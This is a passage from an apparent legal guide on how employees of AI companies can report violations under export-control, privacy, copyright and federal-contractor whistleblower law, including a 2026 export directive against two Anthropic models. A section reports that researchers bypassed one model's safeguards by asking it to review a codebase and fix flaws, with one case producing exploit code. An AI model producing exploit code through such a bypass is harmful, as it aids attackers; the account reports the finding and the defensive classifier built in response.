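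No new list entry for weights appears to have replaced the old one by early December 2026, so unpublished weights are probably unlisted. A company can send them to its London office without a license, but it needs one to send them to a Chinese military-intelligence agency.

The government may well use export controls on AI companies again. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said export controls can keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026).

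### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request for feedback, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). The article's sources in the administration said that officials then spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

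Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

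The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It argued that recalling a model for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

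Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. If that is correct, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But these tests covered only the reported technique, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a way around most of the safeguards at once. Lutnick's letter contained no technical details that would let outsiders weigh the government's evidence against Anthropic's.

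### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown says the exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

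By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of rejecting more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also made four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.
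- It would quickly tell the government about significant misuse and ways around its safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These commitments do not look like license conditions, since no license requirement remains. An employee who reported that Anthropic had broken one would probably be reporting a broken promise rather than an export violation. However, the export regulations and general criminal law both prohibit false statements to BIS. If a company persuaded BIS to lift a control by giving it false test results, an employee who knew this could report a clear breach.

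### Brian Egan's analysis and the dispute over access

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, analyzed the order before the letter was public. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), he identified ECRA as the most likely legal authority for it. He noted that Commerce regularly sends "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters concern particular customers. An order covering every foreign national in the world, for models that had not been export-controlled, was unprecedented.

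Egan expected the order to rest on Commerce's power over activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The published letter instead cited powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and to control items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown thinks the reported cyber capabilities gave the government some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, so it does not seem to justify requiring licenses for Canadians.

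The larger dispute is whether using a model is an export at all. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power.

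The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The critics have the better argument on remote access, but their reasoning does not extend to weights, because someone who receives the weights has the model itself. The essay accepts that sharing weights is probably a release.

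Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had less reason to settle the question. Members of Congress also had doubts about the order. The letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) called it an apparently significant new use of export-control powers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

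Egan's main criticism was that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public unsure what the threat is. Such orders also make whistleblowing harder. Anthropic announced the order within hours, but if another company did not announce one, its employees would have no way of knowing that a foreign colleague's access was illegal.

### When access is a breach

An employee in California could rely on the June order under Section 1102.5, even though the order may be invalid. It was a letter from the commerce secretary, and the company itself obeyed it, which is good evidence that the employee reasonably believed unlicensed access broke the law. The company could not easily object that a letter is neither a statute nor a regulation, because ECRA, which is a statute, makes it unlawful to violate orders issued under it.

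The table shows when Anthropic needed a license to give a foreign national access, according to the government's letters.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 until the letter on June 12 | No | No |
| June 12 to June 26 | Yes | Yes |
| June 26 to June 30 | Yes | Yes, except for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| After the withdrawal on June 30 | No | No |

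If an engineer had noticed on June 20 that an internal tool still gave a Canadian colleague access to Fable 5, the engineer could have reported a breach of federal law, even if the company had left the tool running by accident. The breach would still be reportable today, because withdrawing a control does not legalize earlier violations, and BIS generally has five years to seek a penalty. If the engineer had first seen the colleague use the tool on July 2, there would have been no breach to report, because the control had been withdrawn by then.

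If an Anthropic employee, rather than Amazon, had discovered the technique and told Commerce about it on June 10, the employee would have had no export violation to report, because no license requirement existed yet. The employee would have needed to rely on another law, such as one on deceptive safety claims, even though the government considered the information serious enough to act on within about a day. Export-control law therefore doesn't help employees who warn the government before it knows about a danger, which is when a warning is most useful.

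### Protection and awards

ECRA does not forbid retaliation against employees who report export violations, and it offers them no awards. Section 1102.5 does forbid such retaliation, but only for employees in California. An engineer in another state may have much less protection, since Sarbanes-Oxley would apply only if a listed company had also misled investors about its export compliance or broken an SEC rule.

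The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network runs a whistleblower program for money laundering and sanctions violations. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The program's statute, 31 U.S.C. § 5323, also forbids retaliation, including for reports to a manager. Awards are available only for violations of the laws it lists. The list now includes the emergency-powers law behind many sanctions, which was also the basis for the export regulations for most of the period from 2001 to 2018. It does not include ECRA, the separate statute that Congress then enacted for those regulations.

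The program can still cover some export cases that also involve sanctions violations or money laundering. If an AI company sells model access to a sanctioned Russian bank, an employee can report a sanctions violation, whether or not the access counts as an export. Smuggling often involves money laundering too. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments of Nvidia chips to China, and the charges included money laundering. If a tip leads to a successful sanctions case, the award can also include a share of what another agency, such as BIS, collects based on the same information. The program does not cover violations of export law alone, such as giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague who is not under sanctions.

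The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would fill this gap by adding awards and a ban on retaliation to ECRA. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, says that the bill copies the SEC's whistleblower program and that penalties on violators would pay for it. The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April. Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) reported on June 11 that the Senate's bill was pending in the House. Employees would need to check whether it has since become law before relying on it.

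Despite its name, the bill covers every violation of ECRA and its regulations, including a breach of an order like Lutnick's. Awards would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, however small the fine. In 2023, BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Under the bill, a whistleblower whose tip led to a fine of that size could receive up to $90 million. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. People who aren't U.S. citizens would also qualify, including the industry's many foreign employees.

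The Senate's text has a flaw that Congress could easily fix. It forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower" for reporting a violation to the employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the commerce secretary. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court read a similar definition in Dodd-Frank literally. If a court did the same here, an employee fired before contacting Commerce would be unprotected.

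### Controlled information in the report itself

A report about an AI model can contain information that export law controls. If a model has explained how to produce a listed pathogen, for example, the transcript may be controlled technology. Giving it to an agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the United States is not an export, but emailing it to a British official is. Sharing it within the United States with a colleague or lawyer who is a foreign national may be a deemed export. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover export violations.

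Employees can usually avoid this problem by leaving the dangerous details out of the first report. They can state that the model gave complete instructions, identify the test and its date, and say who has the results. Investigators can then request the transcript through a suitable channel. Military technical data falls under stricter rules, and classified information should not go into an ordinary online tip form.

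An engineer who personally gave a foreign colleague access may also have broken the law. BIS often reduces penalties for people who voluntarily disclose their own violations, but the report could serve as a confession, so it is sensible to speak to a lawyer first.

### Weak security and silent release

Poor protection of model weights does not by itself violate export law. If foreign engineers could open a folder containing the weights but none did, there was probably no release, because BIS does not count potential access as a release. That position helps companies defend remote access to models, but here it weakens the employee's report. Even if an engineer did open the folder, the company would usually need no license now that BIS has abandoned the 2025 rule. If a spy steals the weights and sends them to China, the spy is the exporter and the company is normally the victim.

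Weak security could violate export-control law if the company holds an export license that requires particular safeguards. The company could also violate the regulations by sharing passwords or other access information when it knows that this will cause an unlicensed release. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. If managers issued a new password to a contractor after security staff warned that the contractor was probably passing files to Chinese military intelligence, an employee would have reasonable grounds for a report. An employee who knows only that the company's defenses are poor would do better to look for a false public claim about security or a duty in a federal contract.

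Export law also covers the silent release poorly. BIS has not named the model in a letter, and letting foreigners use it over the internet probably isn't an export. If the company published the weights for anyone to download, the regulations would generally stop covering the weights, because published technology and software are exempt. A company could therefore need a license to send a dangerous model to one blacklisted laboratory but not to publish it for everyone.

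The employee's best argument comes from Section 744.6 of the regulations, which bars Americans from providing, without a license, a service that they know may assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. The employee could argue that the company knows this about its model because its own tests showed extremely effective help and its staff could get around the safeguards. Unlike the criminal statute on weapons instructions, this rule doesn't clearly require the company to know a particular user's plan. The company would reply that the rule concerns actual weapons programs, and that knowing a product could be misused is different from knowing that someone is misusing it. BIS does not appear to have ever applied the rule to the general release of a model, so relying on it would be a considerable risk for the employee.

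A letter from BIS about the model would immediately make any unlicensed foreign access reportable, as one did for Fable 5. Access by Americans would still be legal, even though an American could use the model to make the same weapon.

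## Privacy and copyright law

Privacy and copyright law govern how an AI company handles data. Employees can report specific breaches of these laws, such as an ignored deletion request or a folder of pirated books, which an engineer can identify without predicting what a model might do. But a company can build an extremely dangerous model without breaking either body of law, so an employee worried about a dangerous capability can usually use these laws only to report a data violation.

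### Privacy duties

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers businesses with annual revenue above about $27 million, which includes every frontier AI company. It exempts information that people have lawfully made public, including much of the web text that companies train on, but not private conversations with a chatbot, in which users may discuss an illness or a divorce.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a company must tell users what personal information it collects and why, and use no more than that purpose reasonably requires. It must also delete the information on request, with some exceptions, and protect it with reasonable security. Suppose a company lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and an engineer finds that a faulty filter failed to exclude those conversations. The engineer can report a breach of the CCPA and probably a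 deceptive practice.

A separate California statute covers security breaches. If an outsider acquires certain unencrypted information, such as names with Social Security numbers or email addresses with passwords, the company must notify the people affected. Since January 2026, it has generally had 30 days from discovering the breach to do so. It must also inform the attorney general if it has to notify more than 500 Californians. An employee who knows when the company discovered the breach and when it sent the notices can tell whether it met the deadline.

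The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to general-audience services whose operators actually know a user is a child. A COPPA case about a general-audience chatbot may therefore depend on internal records, such as a support team's notes about accounts that belong to nine-year-olds. The FTC's amended COPPA rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, also requires a written security program and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely.

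Some companies have additional duties under FTC orders. Google and Meta are each subject to a 20-year order that requires a privacy program and regular outside assessments. Breaking an order can lead to civil penalties, which the FTC usually can't seek for a first deceptive claim. For an employee at either company, the order is therefore worth checking as well as the statutes.

### Amazon's penalty over children's recordings

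Amazon, which develops the Alexa voice assistant and large AI models, paid a $25 million penalty under COPPA in 2023. The government alleged that Amazon kept recordings of children's voices indefinitely by default and used them to improve Alexa's understanding of children's speech. It also alleged that Amazon sometimes kept the written transcripts when parents asked it to delete recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to delete inactive child accounts and to stop improving its products with data that users had asked it to delete.

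An engineer who knew about the transcripts could have reported a specific breach by comparing the deletion requests with what was still in the database, without needing an opinion on whether Alexa was good for children.

### Protection for privacy whistleblowers

None of these privacy laws adequately protects an employee who reports a violation. The CCPA forbids retaliation against employees for exercising their own privacy rights, such as asking what data the company holds about them, but not for reporting how the company treats its users. COPPA and the FTC Act do not ban retaliation. In California, Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of any of these laws, because it covers reports of violations of statutes and regulations.

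A California bill, AB 2021, would have added whistleblower protection specific to privacy. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, sponsored the bill and argued that companies' data practices are often hidden and that whistleblowers can face job loss and lawsuits (CalPrivacy, 2026). Under the text published in GovBuddy's *AB 2021* (2026), employees, contractors and agents could sue over retaliation, and a whistleblower whose complaint led to a fine would receive 15 to 33 percent of what remained after a deduction for a grant fund. On a $1 million fine, the deduction would be 5 percent and the award would be between $142,500 and $313,500.

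The awards and the protection for contractors would be new, but Section 1102.5 already gives employees similar protection. The bill appears to have stalled. LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* records no action after March 2, when the bill went to two committees.

### What employees may know about copyright

Whether training on copyrighted work is legal is a difficult question, but the staff who downloaded the copies know where they came from. Downloading from a pirate site is easier to challenge than training on books the company bought. In a lawsuit by authors against Meta, internal messages showed that an engineer said in 2023 that it didn't feel right to use a company laptop for torrenting, a way of sharing files that people often use for pirated books.

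An employee may also know that someone stripped the copyright notices from the training data. Federal law forbids intentionally removing such notices if the person knows, or has reason to know, that this will enable or hide infringement. The AI Beacon (2026) puts damages at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and counts 12 lawsuits against OpenAI that include the claim. However, the claim can depend on whether the training itself was lawful. The judge in the Meta case rejected the plaintiffs' claim about notices because he had already found the training lawful, so there was no infringement to hide.

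Destroying records can be illegal even if the training was lawful. In California, it is a crime to willfully destroy something one knows is about to be produced in a trial or investigation, in order to keep it from being used as evidence. Federal law has similar offenses. According to Law360, in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their messages about deleted training datasets with authors suing the company. The authors say the deleted data included pirated books. A company may delete data for ordinary reasons, and the order did not find that OpenAI committed a crime. An employee who knew why a company deleted such data, and whether it expected a lawsuit at the time, would have important evidence.

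Since January 2026, another California statute has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI has challenged the statute in court. While it remains in force, an employee who knows that a summary is false can report the violation, regardless of whether courts find the training itself legal.

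It is less obvious where to send a copyright report. Copyright owners normally sue to enforce their rights, and no agency does it for them, although the Justice Department can prosecute infringement that is willful and done for profit. Section 1102.5 covers a report to a manager or a prosecutor, but not a private tip to the copyright owners' lawyers.

### The law of AI training in December 2026

Companies defend training as fair use, an exception that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

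| Case | Fair-use ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal trial court in California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated books was not | Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, same court, June 2025 | Training on the authors' books was fair use because they offered too little evidence of harm to the market | Other issues remained for trial |
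| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a competing legal-research tool on Westlaw's summaries was not fair use | The ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania |

The *Bartz* settlement pays about $3,000 per book, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), and covers more than 482,000 works, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Willful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, so Anthropic's theoretical exposure was about $72 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals. A settlement does not bind other courts, so it does not decide whether anyone else's training is legal.

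Meta's victory in *Kadrey* was narrower than the result suggests. According to Contreras (2026), the judge thought that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly.

In *Ross*, the startup had used Westlaw's summaries of court opinions to train a tool that answered the same kind of legal questions as Westlaw. The Third Circuit called this "minimally transformative at best," as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to companies that make chatbots. But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach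 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general chatbot is also a less direct substitute for most of its sources than Ross's tool was for Westlaw, so Madigan's warning is strongest for specialized products.

Many cases are still open. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 suits in late August. In New York, OpenAI has asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in its favor without a trial, and the Copyright Alliance (2026) replied in October that knowingly using pirated sources should count heavily against fair use. In music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge seemed open to the company's fair-use defense on October 21 but called its arguments "slippery" nine days later, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

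### Reasonable belief when the law is unsettled

Unsettled law usually helps an employee, because it is hard to call a belief unreasonable when judges disagree about the same question. But an employee can lose when the law is settled, as happened in *Harper v. Blockbuster* (1998), a federal employment discrimination case. The video-rental chain had fired four men who protested its rule against long hair for men. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against them because earlier decisions had clearly allowed such rules, which made their belief that the rule was illegal unreasonable.

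The law on AI training is not settled. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two judges on the same court ruled two days apart and disagreed about how readily training harms authors' markets. They also gave different weight to piracy, which did not defeat Meta's defense in *Kadrey*. An engineer in California who reports that the company trained on copyrighted books without permission can therefore probably show a reasonable belief that the company broke the law. The engineer's case is stronger if the books were pirated.

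The company would cite Morrison Foerster (2026), which reported that judges are starting to agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favors fair use. If the Ninth Circuit adopts that view and rules that ordinary training is legal, later reports about training alone will start to resemble the protest in *Harper*. The ruling should have little effect on reports about destroyed evidence, so an employee who knows about both the training and the destruction would be better off reporting both.

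### Suchir Balaji's claims about OpenAI

Suchir Balaji, a researcher, left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. In October, he told *The New York Times* that the company's use of copyrighted data broke the law and that chatbots were harming the internet (Fortune, 2024). Part of his job had been to gather data for GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. He had treated this as a research project, for which he thought "you can, generally speaking, train on any data" (PetaPixel, *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company’s Data Scraping Practices*, 2024).

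Balaji also published an essay applying the four fair-use factors to ChatGPT. OpenAI maintains that its training is fair use. Balaji's claims were a serious legal argument from someone who had worked with the data, but they did not establish that OpenAI had broken the law, because no court had yet ruled on fair use in a case about a large language model.

His belief would probably have met the standard of Section 1102.5, but neither that section nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to a newspaper. Had he still worked at OpenAI, the company could probably have dismissed him for the interview without violating either law. He reduced the risk by resigning first, and his essay relied on legal analysis and public research. Fortune (2025) reports that he was prepared to testify in court, which is legally much safer than giving an interview.

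Police found Balaji, 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment on November 26, 2024. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents have questioned that conclusion. No official finding connects his death to what he said about OpenAI.

### Reporting a data breach to draw attention to a danger

An employee who has no legal basis for reporting a dangerous capability may know of a data breach at the same company. Reporting the breach would bring in an agency with legal powers, whose investigators might also notice the dangerous capability. Protection under Section 1102.5 depends on what the employee reasonably believed about the breach, so wanting to draw attention to the capability should not by itself remove that protection.

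Christopher Wylie's 2018 disclosures about Cambridge Analytica show what reporting privacy violations can achieve, and its limits. Wylie revealed that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to aim political advertising at people's psychological weaknesses. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls him one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and notes that he triggered several federal inquiries. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over its privacy practices. The settlement imposed new privacy controls but did not ban psychological targeting in politics.

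An AI employee would probably get a similar result. Privacy investigators will ask whose data leaked and whether the company notified those people. They may lack both the expertise and the authority to judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons. CalPrivacy can order a company to stop violating the CCPA and fine it up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional. The company can keep offering the model after it pays the fine and fixes the database.

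In a few cases the FTC has ordered a company to delete its models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models because the company had developed them with users' photos without proper consent. A similar order could take a dangerous model off the market, but the company could then train another with the same capability on lawfully obtained data.

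The tactic also puts the employee's job at risk. Suppose an engineer reports a data breach to CalPrivacy and, in the same week, tells managers that a new model is too dangerous to release. If the company fires the engineer, it may cite the complaint about the release as a lawful reason, since that complaint may be unprotected. California's divided burden of proof would still help the engineer, but it is best to keep the two complaints in separate messages and record who received each.

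The breach must also be real and worth reporting. An employee who exaggerates a minor lapse to bring in investigators will have less credibility when the investigators ask about the model. Copying users' conversations as evidence could create a second privacy violation, so it is safer to say where the records are.

### When one failure exposes both user data and weights

The tactic works much better if the data problem and the danger have the same cause. Suppose one administrator password opens both the archive of user conversations and the storage that holds the model weights. The CCPA requires reasonable security for the conversations. To provide it, the company would probably have to fix the access system, which would also protect the weights. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet that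 contained users' chats and secret keys to the company's systems.

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made a report of this kind in 2022. He told federal agencies that far too many employees had access to sensitive systems, which he said violated an FTC order on protecting user data. He also warned that foreign governments could exploit this access through agents on Twitter's staff. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. He later testified in the Senate, where the national-security side of his report received much of the attention.

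The CCPA may cover model weights. A 2024 amendment specifies that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information." If a model can recite private details from its training data, an employee could argue that its weights contain personal information and that the company must protect them with reasonable security. This argument follows the text closely, but no court appears to have considered it. The breach notification law defines personal information more narrowly, so a theft of weights would not necessarily require notices.

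### Silent release and weak security

Privacy and copyright law offer almost no help to the employee in the silent release, because releasing a dangerous model neither misuses personal information nor infringes copyright. If the employee also knows that the company trained the model on pirated books, they can report that as a separate breach. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that contain its work, so a copyright case could in theory remove a model. But Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy pirated files and left its Claude models in use.

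Privacy law is better suited to reports about weak security. Because the CCPA requires reasonable security, an employee can report poor protection of user data before anything is stolen. If the same weakness exposes the model weights, the CCPA is a firmer basis for the report than export-control law. If the weights are on a separate system with no user data, the employee must rely on the untested argument that the weights themselves contain personal information.

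Whether employees can invoke privacy law depends largely on whose data is at risk. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI technology from employees' discussions. According to *The New York Times*, executives told staff but not the public, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the warning was part of the reason, while OpenAI said it was not and accused him of leaking information. He would have had a clear privacy statute to cite if he had reported that the same weakness had exposed users' conversations.

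## Federal contracts and British law

Two American statutes protect people who work for federal contractors when they report a danger, even if they can't identify a law that the company has broken. Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 does the same for workers in Britain. Most frontier AI companies sell to the US government, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so these laws may cover much of the industry.

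### Reporting a danger at a federal contractor

The general statute is 41 U.S.C. § 4712. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, a contractor may not punish an employee for reporting any of the following problems, if the employee's belief in it is reasonable:

- serious mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- serious waste of federal funds
- misuse of authority over federal grants or contracts
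- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"
- a legal violation connected with a federal contract or grant

Its defense counterpart, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA and has nearly the same list. Both statutes also cover employees of subcontractors and grant recipients. They apply nationwide, so they can help an engineer in Seattle whom California's Section 1102.5 may not protect.

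The report can go to a member of Congress or a committee's representative, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, a federal employee who oversees the contract, the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency, or a court or grand jury. It can also go to someone at the company who has "the responsibility to investigate, discover, or address misconduct", which describes a compliance officer better than a research manager. Journalists do not qualify. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably doesn't either, unless its staff oversee a contract with the company.

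An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief or has not acted within 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay and legal costs, but no whistleblower award. The burden of proof is divided as under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a strong independent reason for the dismissal can still defeat the claim. In the Fifth Circuit's *Beltran v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2026), an aircraft inspector lost because he had twice refused direct orders and had a long disciplinary record.

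Employees cannot sign these rights away, so a nondisclosure agreement does not remove the protection.

### Must the danger involve the contract?

The other four items on the list mention federal contracts, grants or funds, but the danger clause does not. In § 4712, the clause comes just before "a violation of law, rule, or regulation related to a Federal contract", and a company could argue that "related to a Federal contract" applies to the danger as well. The defense statute makes this argument difficult because, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the danger clause has its own subparagraph, which doesn't mention a contract.

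Courts have mostly considered the clause on violations of law. Sana Kappouta, a linguist for a defense contractor in Baghdad, lost her job after reporting that a drunken colleague had shoved her in the embassy bar. In *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that a violation must relate to the contract's purpose or affect the contractor's services. The court pointed out that Congress had repeated the link to a contract "at each step", but its examples left out the danger clause, and it did not rule on that clause.

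The Eastern District of Virginia's decision in *Ficarra v. SourceAmerica* (2020) is more useful to employers. Eugene Ficarra had reported that his employer was understating its profits on private contracts. The judge required an "actual nexus" to a federal contract, warning that the statutes would otherwise cover virtually every organization that sells to both the government and private customers. The judge also said that the other protected disclosures must all explicitly involve federal contracts. This is wrong for disclosures about danger, which the statutory text he quoted does not explicitly tie to federal contracts.

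The employee has the better argument on the text. But no appeals court appears to have decided the question, and a judge may hesitate to protect every report of a public danger at every company with a federal customer. An employee is therefore safer reporting a danger in a model that the government uses, and mentioning that use in the report.

Even then, a general-purpose model might not satisfy the *Kappouta* test if a court applied it to dangers. A model that attacks computer networks threatens the agency's own network, which clearly affects the service. But a model may still summarize the agency's documents well even if it can help a novice make a pathogen, so an employee reporting the biological danger would depend much more on the broader reading of the clause.

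### What makes a danger substantial and specific

Courts interpret these words using cases about federal employees. According to the National Law Review, the employee should state the nature of the harm, how likely it is and when it may occur. The leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who had spoken publicly about a shortage of officers. In 2008, a federal appeals court said that a danger does not qualify if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. Chambers had connected the shortage to an increase in accidents on a particular parkway, and she won reinstatement in 2011.

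A report that "advanced AI could kill millions of people" would probably fail this test. It would do much better if it stated that most novices in a recent trial got workable instructions for a named pathogen, that testers had bypassed the safeguards within an hour, and that the release was due on Tuesday. The company would reply that no harm occurs unless a stranger decides to commit mass murder. With hundreds of millions of users, that is not improbable, but nobody can say how likely it is in a given year. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests broadening the test to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help most with severe dangers whose timing is hard to predict.

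The employee must also present the facts as a problem. In *Krzesni v. Wellpinit School District* (2026), the district had spent $55,011.05 of a federal grant on a trip to Hawaii without approval. David Krzesni, the grant project's director, listed the trip in an annual report and described its benefits. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not a protected disclosure because nothing in the report suggested misconduct. An AI researcher who enters an alarming score in a routine test report whose summary describes the safeguards as adequate could lose for the same reason.

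### Which AI companies are federal contractors

In mid-2025, the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It later gave its staff access to Google's Gemini and other companies' models through a website called GenAI.mil. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged nominal prices of $1 per agency for ChatGPT or Claude, 47 cents for Gemini and 42 cents for xAI's Grok. The Grok arrangement runs until March 2027.

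These agreements can change quickly. In early 2026, a dispute over military uses of Claude led President Trump to order agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued. An Anthropic employee would need to check which federal contracts the company still has. Meta may not count as a contractor, because its arrangement with the government concerned Llama models that anyone can download for free.

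Coverage can also depend on the form of the agreement. OpenAI's 2025 defense award was an "other transaction" agreement, an arrangement for prototypes that falls outside most procurement rules. Section 4701 defines a contractor as someone with a "contract", and a company could argue that such an agreement isn't one. An ordinary sale to a civilian agency would avoid this problem, because § 4712 would apply.

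The award also went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*, a federal judge read § 4712 as covering retaliation by the employee's own employer or, at most, by a company with similar authority over the employee. An engineer employed elsewhere in the corporate group could argue that their employer is a subcontractor because it supplies the model to the subsidiary. That seems right, but the company's lawyers could dispute it. *Angeline* also limits § 4712's protection for outside evaluators, because an AI company that only ends their access to a model has not dismissed them.

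### Work for intelligence agencies

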